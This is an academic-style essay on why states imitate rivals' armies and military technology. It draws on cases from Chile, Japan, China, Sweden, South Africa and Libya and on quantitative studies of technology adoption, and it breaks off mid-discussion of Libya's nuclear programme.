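Chilean soldiers adopted the spiked helmet and the goose step along with the rifles and the war academy, though the helmet did not help them hold territory such as the Atacama Desert. Nunn (2004), in *Peace and War in Latin America*, writes that such things "did not turn Chileans into Germans", and notes that most foreign scholars have recognised the limits of the reforms. He doubts that either Chile or Argentina could have sustained a long war between 1890 and 1914, because neither state could mobilise its country's resources.

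In 1905 the Colombian envoy Rafael Uribe Uribe attended a military review in Santiago, and Camacho Arango counts the impression it made on him among the reasons that Colombia hired a Chilean mission two years later. Ecuador and El Salvador also hired Chileans. The Chileans were cheaper than Europeans and spoke Spanish, but their army was itself a copy of a foreign model and had not fought a foreign war since Körner's arrival. Colombia also had a reason to befriend Chile, since both countries expected trouble with Peru.

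Camacho Arango's account also suggests that foreign threat doesn't fully explain Chile's reform. For his first six years Körner was mainly a teacher, and President Balmaceda's government put most of its effort into the navy and fortifying ports. In the civil war of 1891 Körner joined the rebels, who won, dismissed the officers loyal to Balmaceda, and made Körner chief of the general staff. He was able to bring in the large mission of 1895 only after that. Peru's reform also followed a civil war that the government's troops had lost. Fear of neighbours may explain why Chile and Peru wanted better armies, but the reforms happened when they did largely because the people blocking them had been removed.

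Governments also wanted protection from their own citizens, and the new armies helped provide it. In *Reining in Rebellion*, Madrid and Schenoni (2023) count the region's revolts between 1830 and 1929 and attribute much of their decline to larger, more professional armies. Across ten countries, an average of 45 revolts with at least 500 rebels were active per decade before 1900, and 21 per decade afterwards. The drop was in rebellions led from outside the state. Military coups did not become much rarer, and a professional officer corps may have made some of them easier.

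The reforms therefore suited suppressing uprisings much better than fighting foreign wars. An army that can't sustain a foreign campaign may still crush a provincial uprising, so copying made sense if governments mainly feared uprisings. The theory that states copy in response to foreign threats roughly predicts the order in which countries copied, but it leaves out part of their motive.

Of these cases, Brazil comes closest to testing whether states are punished for failing to copy their rivals, and its punishment was light. Argentina became the continent's leading military power by 1914, so Brazil lost rank. But no neighbour invaded Brazil, and in 1903 it obtained the rubber-rich territory of Acre from Bolivia, whose army was even weaker. During the Second World War, Brazil allied with the United States while many Argentine officers sympathised with the Axis, and the balance shifted back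 towards Brazil. It had made up for its late start partly by gaining a powerful ally, as Waltz's theory allows.

### Meiji Japan and Qing China

Japan and China both faced Western powers they could not defeat. Britain forced China to open its ports in 1842, and American warships did much the same to Japan in the 1850s. Both governments bought foreign weapons, built arsenals and hired foreign instructors. By 1885 China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships with heavier guns and armour than any Japanese ship. But when the two countries went to war over Korea in 1894, Japan destroyed that fleet, and in 1895 China had to give up Taiwan and pay an enormous indemnity.

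The difference lay mostly in what each government could change at home. Japan's new leaders, who seized power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor, abolished the feudal domains in 1871. Two years later they introduced conscription and a national land tax. They also ended the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. By the time the conscript army had defeated a samurai rebellion in 1877, Japan had one treasury and one army.

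The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, left most of its military reform to provincial governors. They paid for arsenals and fleets out of regional funds and were protective of them, so when war with Japan began in 1894, one regional fleet fought and the others largely stayed out. Zuo writes that Qing revenue never exceeded 4% of the country's output, and that reformers in the provinces were weaker than the officials who opposed them. In Japan, reformers controlled the state. He concludes that governments generally did better when they reformed the state before the army than when they hoped a new army would modernise the state.

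This contrast fits Taliaferro's theory of state-building, in which a threatened state struggles to copy its rivals if it can't raise enough resources at home. A state with plenty of capacity and less to fear can experiment with its own innovations. Over time, a weak government may try to raise its capacity by promoting nationalism. Japan did this energetically through schools, the army and the cult of the emperor. The Qing had more trouble because the dynasty was Manchu and most of its subjects were Han Chinese, so promoting nationalism could turn them against the dynasty.

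Two cases can't settle the matter, since China differed from Japan in many other ways. It was far larger, and from 1850 to 1864 it went through the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people. But China was in at least as much danger as Japan, so differences in threat can't explain the difference in reform.

Officers' careers show how copying can take hold inside an army. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana 2019) compares Meiji Japan with Indonesia between 1950 and 1991. About half of the 684 Japanese generals and admirals it examined had some background in Western studies, and those who did were more likely to retire at the highest ranks. Japan hired its foreign trainers under commercial contracts, so it could decide what they taught and adapt the lessons. Its academies and war colleges also selected officers by competitive examination.

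Thousands of Indonesian officers trained with the Americans, yet their army did not thoroughly adopt American methods. Only about 16% of 677 army generals had some American education or training, and it did not noticeably help their careers. This figure is not directly comparable with the Japanese percentage, because Western studies in Japan covered more than time spent abroad. The United States treated the courses as a way to win friends against communism, and the Indonesian army valued higher education largely for its political uses. The case counts against the expectation of some sociologists that professional training makes organisations alike, since training changed little in an army that did not favour trained officers for promotion.

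Japan's choice of army model also fits neorealism less neatly than Waltz suggested. Its government invited a new French mission in 1872, the year after France lost the Franco-Prussian War. French instructors had worked in Japan before, and many officers already knew the French system. Japan set up a Prussian-style general staff in 1878 but did not bring in the Prussian major Jakob Meckel until 1885. It did eventually choose the winner's model, but habit and convenience had a large influence on its choices in the fourteen years after the war.

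China's experience after 1895 suggests why a ruler might hesitate to copy foreign armies. Defeat persuaded the Qing court to train a New Army with German and Japanese help and, in 1905, to abolish the examinations that had selected officials for centuries. In October 1911 soldiers of the New Army mutinied at Wuchang. Within four months the last emperor had abdicated, though the state survived as a republic. The Ottoman sultan Selim III had lost his throne after attempting similar reforms a century earlier, but in his case the old troops rebelled rather than the new ones. Delay that looks foolish to outsiders may therefore reflect a ruler's sound judgment that reform could lead his own soldiers to overthrow him.

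China was not forgoing modern weapons, though. It wanted them, paid for them and could not organise their use.

### Whether defeat teaches

Waltz's theory depends on states learning from defeat, and some have. Prussia rebuilt its army after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, and France borrowed Prussian methods after losing to Prussia in 1870–71. In nineteenth-century Latin America, however, defeat more often left states less able to reform.

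The political scientist Luis Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that preparing for war strengthens any government for a while, because it has to tax, recruit and keep order, but that whether the gains last depends on the war's outcome (Schenoni). Victory makes the wartime leaders and their policies popular, so the new offices and taxes stay. If the state loses, those leaders are disgraced and their opponents dismantle what they built.

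Schenoni tests this with railway mileage and government revenue per head. Most of the countries had been on similar paths before their wars, and luck decided many of the outcomes, so he can compare how winners and losers changed afterwards. Economists call this method difference in differences:

effect of defeat = (losers after − losers before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

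Two hypothetical countries start with 100 miles of railway each. Twenty years after they fight a war, the winner has 500 miles and the loser has 300. The estimated effect of losing is (300 − 100) − (500 − 100), or −200 miles, even though the loser's network has tripled.

Schenoni (2025) reports in *Beyond Colonialism* that defeat markedly reduced both railway growth and revenue for more than two decades, even after he allowed for economic growth and exports. He adds on the blog Broadstreet that the gap between losers and winners widened over time, which wartime destruction alone would not explain. Because he compares losers with winners, part of the gap may come from the winners' gains. A country that stayed out of the war might have fallen less far behind the winner than the loser did.

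Schenoni's most striking case is Paraguay, which had eagerly copied foreign models. Before 1864 it imported large quantities of weapons, hired foreign officers, including a Hungarian lieutenant colonel, and built up an arms industry. Its army of more than 30,000 men was among the strongest in the region. It then fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay together and lost a large part of its population. Schenoni used data from other countries to estimate how Paraguay would have developed if it had not been defeated. He estimated that two decades after the war, it would have had over 250 more miles of railway and three times as much revenue as it actually did.

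All the states that fought in the region's late nineteenth-century wars survived, so the losers' punishment was a loss of rank. But Paraguay didn't lose rank because it had failed to modernise. Schenoni considers it the most capable state in the war, and its military strength may even have encouraged its ruler, Francisco Solano López, to fight two much larger neighbours at once. If the better-organised state can lose this badly, a country's fall after a war is poor evidence that it had failed to copy its rivals.

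Peru and Bolivia, which lost the War of the Pacific, eventually reformed their armies. Peru had French instructors by 1896, and Bolivia hired a French mission in 1905 and a German one in 1910. Chile, which won the war, had started about a decade before either. Its army grew from an average of 9,400 men in the last thirty years of the nineteenth century to 24,900 in the first thirty of the twentieth. Peru's grew from 6,500 to 7,800 between the same periods.

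Defeat gives a government a reason to copy its rival but may leave it without the means. France could reform after 1870 because it was still rich, and it paid off its indemnity ahead of schedule. Another state might take a long time to reform after losing a war, either because nobody felt threatened or because the state was too damaged to respond. Researchers can tell which only from records of budgets and cabinet debates.

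### Armies and weapons as marks of statehood

The Irish Free State, founded in 1922, had unusually good evidence about how to fight its most likely enemy. From 1919 to 1921, the Irish Republican Army had ambushed British troops and police in small, mobile groups, which helped bring the British government to negotiate. But the new state built a regular army that resembled the British one. In *Transnational Norms and Military Development* (2001), Theo Farrell argues that Irish officers did this because they shared the idea of a proper army held by military professionals internationally.

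Farrell's main argument is that a regular army did not suit Ireland's needs. Ireland could afford only a modest one, which could not have stopped a British invasion. Planning for guerrilla resistance would have been cheaper, and Ireland had already fought that way in its war for independence. Indonesia had also fought a guerrilla war for independence, but unlike Ireland it built its doctrine on that experience.

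A realist can still explain a good deal of this. The Irish government first fought other Irishmen, in the civil war of 1922 and 1923, and it needed disciplined troops who would obey it. Some of its officers mutinied in 1924, which gave ministers another reason to prefer a conventional chain of command to self-directed local bands. Britain was also unlikely to let any other power take Ireland. A country in that position can safely keep an army that would lose a war, so Farrell's case shows that states copy for professional respectability when competition is weak, but not that they would do so with a hostile army on the border.

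According to Zuo's summary of Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman's 1996 work, they argued that conventional weapons spread because armies and their equipment are symbols of a modern nation-state, not because of technical capacity or security needs. On this view, new states acquire them much as they acquire flags and airlines. Eyre and Suchman expected the symbolic motive to matter most for conspicuous weapons such as supersonic fighters, and less for more ordinary equipment.

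Researchers can check that expectation. Suppose a small country buys four supersonic jets but few spare parts, and can keep only one of them flying. Fear of an air attack wouldn't easily explain the purchase, because the same money might have bought a working radar and anti-aircraft guns. But the government could also have bought the jets to please air force officers who might otherwise plan a coup, or to impress a neighbour that doesn't know how many can fly. The prestige of owning jets can also help deter an attack. Zuo also objects that Eyre and Suchman don't adequately explain where the international norms come from or why they change, and powerful states' armies are an obvious source.

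The oldest case is also the hardest to interpret. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that Korea and Japan built centralised states between the fifth and ninth centuries by copying China, about a thousand years before comparable states formed in Europe. War between states was rare in the region by European standards. They think rulers adopted Chinese law codes, ranks and taxes for prestige and to strengthen the court against the nobility.

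Fear may have driven some of the borrowing, though much of it looks like admiration. In 710 Japan moved its court to a new capital at Nara, laid out on a grid like the Chinese capital, Chang'an. Japan was an island country that China had never invaded, but its government had reason to be nervous because Chinese and Korean forces had destroyed a Japanese expedition off the Korean coast in 663. After that defeat Japan built forts and signal beacons in the west, and in 670 it compiled a national household register, which was useful for both taxation and conscription. In Korea three kingdoms fought one another for centuries, until Silla destroyed the other two in the 660s with Chinese help.

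The choice of China as a model doesn't show whether fear or prestige drove the copying, because China was both the strongest state in the region and the most admired. The timing suggests fear for the forts and perhaps the register, and prestige for the street plan. It would not be surprising if both motives shaped the same reform. A court that both feared China and wanted to resemble it would have ordered much the same law code.

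Colin Elman tested neorealism against theories of how organisations behave by comparing how the United States and the Soviet Union developed armoured forces between the world wars. According to Zuo, he found that both explained part of what happened, and that neorealism explained more. Elman thought a state's response to a new military practice depended on the threat or opportunity it presented, how good the state's information about it was, and how likely and how intense a war would be.

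These cases are biased toward states that copied foreign armies. Foreign missions leave contracts, photographs and memoirs, so historians know a great deal about Körner and Meckel. A cabinet that considered the Prussian system, decided it could do without it, and was never attacked may have left only a line in the minutes, and historians are unlikely to write about it.

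## Statistics on technology adoption and the obstacles to copying

The case studies are biased towards states that copied. Statistics on technology use partly correct this because they also cover countries that were slow to build railways or install telephones. With data on enough countries and years, researchers can test whether states adopt new technology faster when they have more to fear from each other.

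### Twenty technologies over two centuries

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracked twenty technologies in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The technologies included railways, telegrams, ships, tractors, electricity, steelmaking, computers and mobile phones. For each country, they calculated how much each technology's use per person grew each year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones would not appear technologically backward.

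Their explanation begins with domestic politics. People who lose from a new technology, such as canal owners who lose business to a railway, press the government to block it. A government that fears its rivals has more reason to overrule these opponents. In 1931, for example, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

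Milner and Solstad turn this into a model in which a government may get into a dispute with another state. If the two are close in strength, both stand firm. If they are far apart, the weaker one gives way. New technology adds a little strength, which is most useful to a state with many rivals of about its own strength. The pressure to adopt therefore depends on two quantities:

pressure = p / γ

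Here p is the chance that a dispute arises, and γ measures how widely strength varies between states. If γ doubles and p stays the same, the pressure halves.

To measure the distribution of power, they averaged each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then combined these averages, s₁ to sₙ for n states, into an index:

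concentration = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 if all states have equal power and 1 if one state has all of it. If one of five states had 60% of the power and the other four had 10% each, the index would be 0.5. Its actual value has varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

At the average level of concentration, technology use per person grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, the predicted rate was 5.6%. Over twenty years, use per person would roughly triple at the higher rate and grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the lower one.

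These estimates allow for wars, civil wars, democracy and how widely other countries already used the technology. The result also held when Milner and Solstad controlled for income per person and for military spending by neighbours and great powers. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival, the estimated effect grew by about a fifth, as one would expect if governments were adopting technology for security. They got similar results when they recalculated concentration without steel and energy, in case those industries were affecting the measures of both concentration and adoption.

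The main weakness is that concentration has only one value for the whole world each year, so the study's more than 80,000 observations of countries and technologies contain far less independent information about the effect of concentration. Milner and Solstad therefore also averaged adoption across the world, which left 188 yearly observations. Concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption.

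Even 188 is a generous count, because one year's adoption rate closely resembles the next. In their *Online Appendix*, Milner and Solstad show that the immediate effect of concentration falls to about a fifth when they control for the previous year's adoption rate, though a small yearly effect can still add up over time. They also counted the great-power coalitions that could control at least half of all great-power resources. This measure is closest to the neorealist idea of balancing, but its effect disappears in the worldwide test when they control for the spread of democracy.

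Past changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but the reverse was not true. This makes it less likely that faster adoption caused the changes in concentration, at least in the short run. Some third development could still have affected concentration first and adoption later.

Neorealists would expect major powers to respond most strongly, since they compete hardest. The estimated effect was slightly smaller for major powers than for minor ones, but the estimate for major powers is too uncertain to tell whether the difference is real.

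The study measures how fast countries adopted technology, which indicates how much pressure they were under to adopt it. Its results support the claim that competition pushes states to keep up. It does not track whether slow adopters lost wars, territory or influence, so it does not test the claim that states that fall behind suffer for it.

### Sweden builds its railways

By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting proposals for state-funded railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts had also failed, including two by Count Adolf von Rosen in the 1840s. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera.

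The Crimean War broke out that October. Parliament met the following month and soon decided to invest heavily in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later financed them as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government put Nils Ericson, a colonel in the navy's engineering corps, in charge of construction, and he planned the lines with defence in mind. In the early 1870s the state spent almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

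The new policy came about because the war had made defence more urgent, not because of a discovery about railways. Milner and Solstad point out that people had known for years that trains could move troops.

The case fits their theory less well than it first appears. Concentration fell by about a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by their estimates would raise yearly growth in technology use by less than half a percentage point. Stockholm was reacting to a war between great powers that involved Russia, which had taken Finland from Sweden in 1809. The case is better evidence that a nearby danger can break a political deadlock than that the worldwide distribution of power can. People who wanted railways for trade would also have had reason to argue for them on defence grounds that winter.

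### Weapons before the Industrial Revolution

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied almost 10,000 years of history before the Industrial Revolution. They used Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological evidence, to compare 373 independent societies, from villages to empires, in 35 small regions around the world. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies, including metals, projectiles, armour, animals and fortifications, a society used on a significant scale, and combined the results into one score.

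One idea they tested was that technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing inventions to build on:

dT/dt = k × N × T

T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. If either N or T doubles, technology grows twice as fast.

They then checked which conditions in one century predicted a region's score in the next. The best predictor was the region's existing score. Other predictors were world population, the spread of iron and horse riding, and closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade routes that connected eastern and western Eurasia. Regions also scored higher when societies with related languages had advanced weapons. A society's own size and the sophistication of its government had no clear effect on its later score, although large, complex societies tended to have advanced weapons at the time.

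Cavalry fits the neorealist account well. Mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which adopted cavalry and improved their armour, crossbows and walls. Small societies could keep up too. Arabia adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, when trade tied it more closely to the Roman and Persian empires.

These results are consistent with Dafoe's argument that competition shapes technology over the long run more than any one society's choices do. But a study that uses century-long steps can easily miss a state that lagged for sixty years and lost a war as a result. World population is also the same for every region at a given date, so it could be a proxy for anything else that grew over time.

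A more serious problem is that Turchin and colleagues cannot yet separate societies that adopted new weapons from those whose conquerors brought them, so they can't distinguish selection by learning from selection by elimination. If an empire took over a region and stationed its army there, the region's score rose just as it would have if the inhabitants had copied the empire. The study also has no direct measure of how often these societies fought.

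### The money and organisation that copying takes

A threatened state may want a weapon and still be unable to adopt it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. As Milner and Solstad summarise it, how an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Expensive weapons that force an armed service to reorganise spread slowly, and the few states that master them keep their advantage longer than they would with cheap weapons that suit an army's existing habits.

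Aircraft carriers, one of Horowitz's examples, are expensive to build and need aircraft, escorts and supply ships. Crews have to learn to launch and land dozens of planes on a moving deck, and navies once run by battleship officers have to give pilots authority. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and other navies could see what it was for. Yet by 1941 only Britain, the United States and Japan had more than one or two. Germany launched the *Graf Zeppelin* in 1938 but never finished it, partly because its navy and air force quarrelled over control of the planes.

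Britain had money and an early lead in naval aviation, but it lost that lead through poor organisation. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar years and gave them low priority.

The theory partly fills a gap in Waltz's account by predicting which threatened states will fail to copy. But organisational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. If a researcher calls a navy inflexible only because it failed to adopt carriers, the explanation is circular, as is Waltz's reasoning about exposure to competition.

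### Why stolen plans are not enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that it has become much harder for a state that is behind to catch up cheaply, although many scholars have assumed that it can because others have already paid for the research. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, its large guns and speed made older battleships look obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. China struggled for decades to build fighters that could rival American ones, although it had far better access to foreign technology than Germany did.

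One reason is that modern weapons have many parts that must all work. Suppose a machine has 1,000 essential parts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that every part works is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. With 10,000 parts, it is only about 37%. More complex machines therefore need much more reliable parts. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

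A spy can steal a design without learning how to manufacture it. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, interviewed by Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, give examples of tiny mistakes that can ruin a weapon, such as impurities in a turbine blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong width. Two sound parts can also corrode each other when they touch. Engineers learn to avoid such problems through experience, and the knowledge is spread among thousands of people. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

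They told Gady that engineers and military staff mostly agreed with them, while political scientists often objected that a determined government will find a way to copy the technology. They answered that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Since 2019, China has equipped its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines and produced it in large numbers. The political scientists were therefore partly right, but China took about four decades to do this, and a state that needs the weapon in its next war may not have that long. Gilli and Gilli argued that copying had become much harder, not that it was impossible.

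Their argument works less well for simple weapons. They also said in the interview that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away, and that drones were harder to build and use than people thought. Since then, both sides in Russia's war against Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers. Those drones are far simpler than a stealth fighter, and Horowitz's theory would predict their rapid spread because they cost little and small units can learn to use them quickly.

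### Spreading a technology through an economy

Owning a few examples of a technology may do little for a country that can't use it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies this point to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. To explain how great powers rise, he asks which country spread the new technology most successfully through its whole economy, while other theories often focus on which country first dominated new industries.

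The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) summarizes Ding's book of the same name, which studies three periods. Britain took the lead in the First Industrial Revolution, the United States and Germany overtook Britain in the Second, and Japan challenged American technological dominance in the Third, the information revolution. Ding attributes much of these outcomes to institutions that helped ordinary firms use the new methods. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States trained many mechanical engineers and used machine tools in a wide range of industries.

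How widely a country uses an invention can matter more than whether it was first to have it. Suppose an invention makes any business that uses it 20% more productive. The country that invented it uses it in only a tenth of its economy after twenty years, so its total output rises by about 2%. Another country copies the invention five years late but spreads it through half of its economy, and its output rises by about 10%.

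The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) uses the term "diffusion deficit" to describe the gap when a country is good at innovating but poor at spreading what it invents. Such a country is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest. In many countries the two abilities go together, because the inventor has a head start and foreigners lack the practical knowledge that went into the original.

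Armed forces depend on the wider economy in the same way. *Engines of power* examines how they adopted electricity, which they used for communications, fortifications, transport and controlling weapons. Electricity also helped factories produce more military equipment. Adoption took many decades, and armed forces made better use of electricity when they could draw on plenty of civilian electrical engineers, companies and infrastructure. A state could therefore buy the latest electrical equipment for its armed forces and still get less from it than a more electrified rival.

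In a podcast transcript from ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding says that his book is about how new technology helped Britain become the leader in productivity and economic efficiency, and is not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He has only three main cases, and a country can lose economic rank without becoming less safe. Still, his theory suggests that a state can adopt a technology on time and fall behind because too few of its firms use it.

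### When a new method weakens an army

Copying and innovating can also do harm. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that harm is most likely when an armed service has growing commitments and a shrinking budget. Its leaders then gamble on a new way of fighting and cut older forces to pay for it before they know whether it works. If it fails, the service has lost its old methods as well.

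Kuo compares the British and German armies, which both developed new kinds of tank warfare between the world wars. The Germans combined tanks with infantry and artillery. The British built brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little support. When the two armies fought in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British often did badly and had to relearn how to use tanks, infantry and guns together.

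The comparison is useful because both armies innovated, so a failure to modernise can't explain the difference. But it covers only two armies in one campaign, and they also differed in their commanders, training and guns. The British did win at El Alamein in late 1942, when they had many more tanks than their opponents and better cooperation between their forces.

Kuo also found that scholars had rarely looked for harmful innovations. An earlier review had noted that they generally studied only reforms that made armies more effective. If failed reforms don't count as innovations, innovation will always seem beneficial. A state that waits may learn from a rival's mistakes instead of making them itself, but the lesson will come too late if the state then needs twenty years to catch up.

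### Being unable, having a substitute, or choosing to go without

A state may lack a weapon because it can't build or buy one, because it has something else that serves the same purpose, or because it has chosen to do without. Only the third reason is restraint. Germany's unfinished carrier is an example of the first. The Soviet Union is an example of the second. For much of the Cold War it had no large carriers like the American ones, but it competed with the United States by building submarines and long-range missiles to sink American carriers.

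Substitutes can be much cheaper than the weapons they oppose. Gady put the price of a long-range anti-ship missile at between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, compared with more than $13 billion for the American carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. Mauro Gilli replied that China was also building carriers, so its government apparently did not think missiles were enough. It might also want carriers for prestige or for operations far from home, which missiles on the Chinese coast can't provide.

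An invented example shows what happens when a study mixes these groups together. Suppose that 10% of the states with a certain weapon later lose a war, and that 100 other states lack it:

| Why the state lacks the weapon | States | Later lose a war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't build or buy it | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| It has a substitute | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| It has chosen to go without | 10 | 1 | 10% |
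| All states without it | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The ten states that chose to go without the weapon did no worse than the states that had it. Most of the extra defeats among the 100 states without it came from those that couldn't get it, which may have lost because they were poor or badly organised. A researcher who compared all 100 with the states that had the weapon would conclude that going without it more than doubles the risk of defeat.

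Studying only the ten states that chose to go without a weapon can also mislead, because governments are more likely to give one up when they feel safe. Their good record might reflect peaceful neighbours or a strong ally.

A state can also move from one group to another. Gilli and Gilli told Gady that experience in weapons production disappears quickly when nobody uses it and takes great effort to regain. Britain lost such experience in the 1990s, when it went several years without designing a new nuclear submarine. So many skilled people had left by the time work began on the Astute class that the first boat was years late and the builders needed help from an American shipyard. A government that chooses to give up a weapon may no longer be able to make one if it later changes its mind.

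## States that renounced a weapon or an army, and what became of them

Few governments have given up a valuable weapon that they had or could have built. These cases are the closest thing in history to a test of what happens to states that do, and both sides of disarmament debates often cite them. Several look different once one checks what the state actually had and who was protecting it.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

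Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword and did not use guns for more than two hundred years. Writers who follow him usually say this happened because the ruling warriors admired swords and disliked a weapon that let any peasant kill a trained fighter.

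Perrin thought the story proved that people can control technology. *a giant step back*, a 1979 review of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, accepted the history but doubted his conclusion, because Japan was then feudal, closed to most foreigners and in a long period of peace.

Historians of Japan have since rejected much of the history as well, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly cared about who wore swords in public, since swords marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. In part of the Kumamoto domain they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687 they had more than 1,000, while the warriors had 200. Even after a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, a new lord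 returned the 324 guns that his predecessor had confiscated from surviving rebels.

The Japanese mostly gave up shooting at each other rather than guns themselves. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also informally understood that neither would fire on the other, and villages decided which of their members could be trusted with a gun. Enomoto therefore treats the period as a success of gun control rather than of abolition.

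Japan did not keep up with foreign armies, although counts of guns don't show this. Its smiths went on making matchlocks, which a soldier fires with a smouldering cord, long after European armies had changed to flintlocks. The shogunate's decision in 1635 to forbid lords to own large ships is a better example of forgoing a weapon. The shogunate feared that lords would use the ships against it. It also stopped Japanese people from travelling abroad.

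This did Japan no military harm for two centuries. The shogunate had already defeated its rivals at home, and Qing China did not try to invade. Britain's victory over China in 1842 alarmed Japanese officials, who withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships, but they were slower to modernise. Takashima Shūhan, an official from Nagasaki who had demonstrated Western artillery drill near the capital in 1841, spent most of the next decade in custody.

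In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded a treaty. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships within months, but this was far too late to build a fleet before Perry returned in February 1854 with a bigger squadron. He obtained a treaty that opened two ports. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's tariffs and exempted Westerners from its courts. The shogunate fell in 1868, and Japan did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911.

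The state survived, so Japan was punished only with a loss of rank and some sovereignty. A lack of guns probably did not cause even that. Perry's advantage was his steamships and heavy shell-firing guns, which came from an industrial revolution that no Asian country had gone through. China had fought large wars with firearms in the meantime and still lost to Britain. The Japanese case is better evidence that isolation can protect a state for a long time, and that foreign technology can end the isolation faster than the state can respond.

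### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. Its supreme commander publicly argued for them in 1954, and by the late 1950s the country had the engineers and the uranium to build them. The Soviet Union, across the Baltic, was building up a large arsenal. Yet Sweden never built a bomb, and in 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

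Sweden decided against building a nuclear bomb partly because it would have competed for funds with the air force, which was among the largest in the world. Many members of the governing Social Democratic party also opposed the bomb. And defence planners came to believe that the Soviet Union would attack Sweden only as part of a wider war, in which most Soviet forces would be busy elsewhere. Sweden was officially neutral, but a government commission revealed in 1994 that the country had secretly prepared to receive Western help, and a 1960 American policy paper favoured giving it.

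Nobody attacked Sweden. The worst scare came in October 1981, when a Soviet submarine ran aground near the naval base at Karlskrona and Swedish scientists measured radiation that suggested it carried nuclear torpedoes. Sweden felt less safe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it dropped its policy of staying out of alliances and joined NATO in March 2024. A neorealist can fairly call this external balancing. Sweden suffered little from going without the bomb for more than half a century, but even before it joined NATO it had strong conventional forces and a probable protector.

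South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It had finished six by the end of the 1980s. The government hoped that if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, revealing the bombs would frighten Western governments into helping. It never had a realistic plan for using them in battle.

By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, that danger was disappearing. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He had the weapons dismantled, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the public about the programme only in 1993. Some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave bombs to the African National Congress, which won the 1994 election.

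No country has attacked South Africa since it gave up its bombs. We can learn little from that about whether disarmament is dangerous, because the threat had already gone. By then the bombs had almost no military value, and nobody nearby had similar weapons.

### Libya gives up a bomb it did not have

Many people conclude from Libya and Ukraine that a state that gives up nuclear weapons will be attacked. North Korean officials have cited Libya since 2011 to explain why they will not disarm.

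Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States and its allies lifted sanctions in return. In 2011 Libyans rose against him, and when his troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, Western air forces began bombing them under a United Nations resolution. Rebels captured and killed him that October.

But Libya never had a nuclear weapon to give up. It had bought a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Many of the parts were still in their crates when inspectors arrived. Libya was closer to being unable to build a bomb than to choosing not to. It lacked the engineers to run thousands of centrifuges, and after working on the problem intermittently since the 1970s without success, it might not have solved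 it by 2011 even if it had continued.

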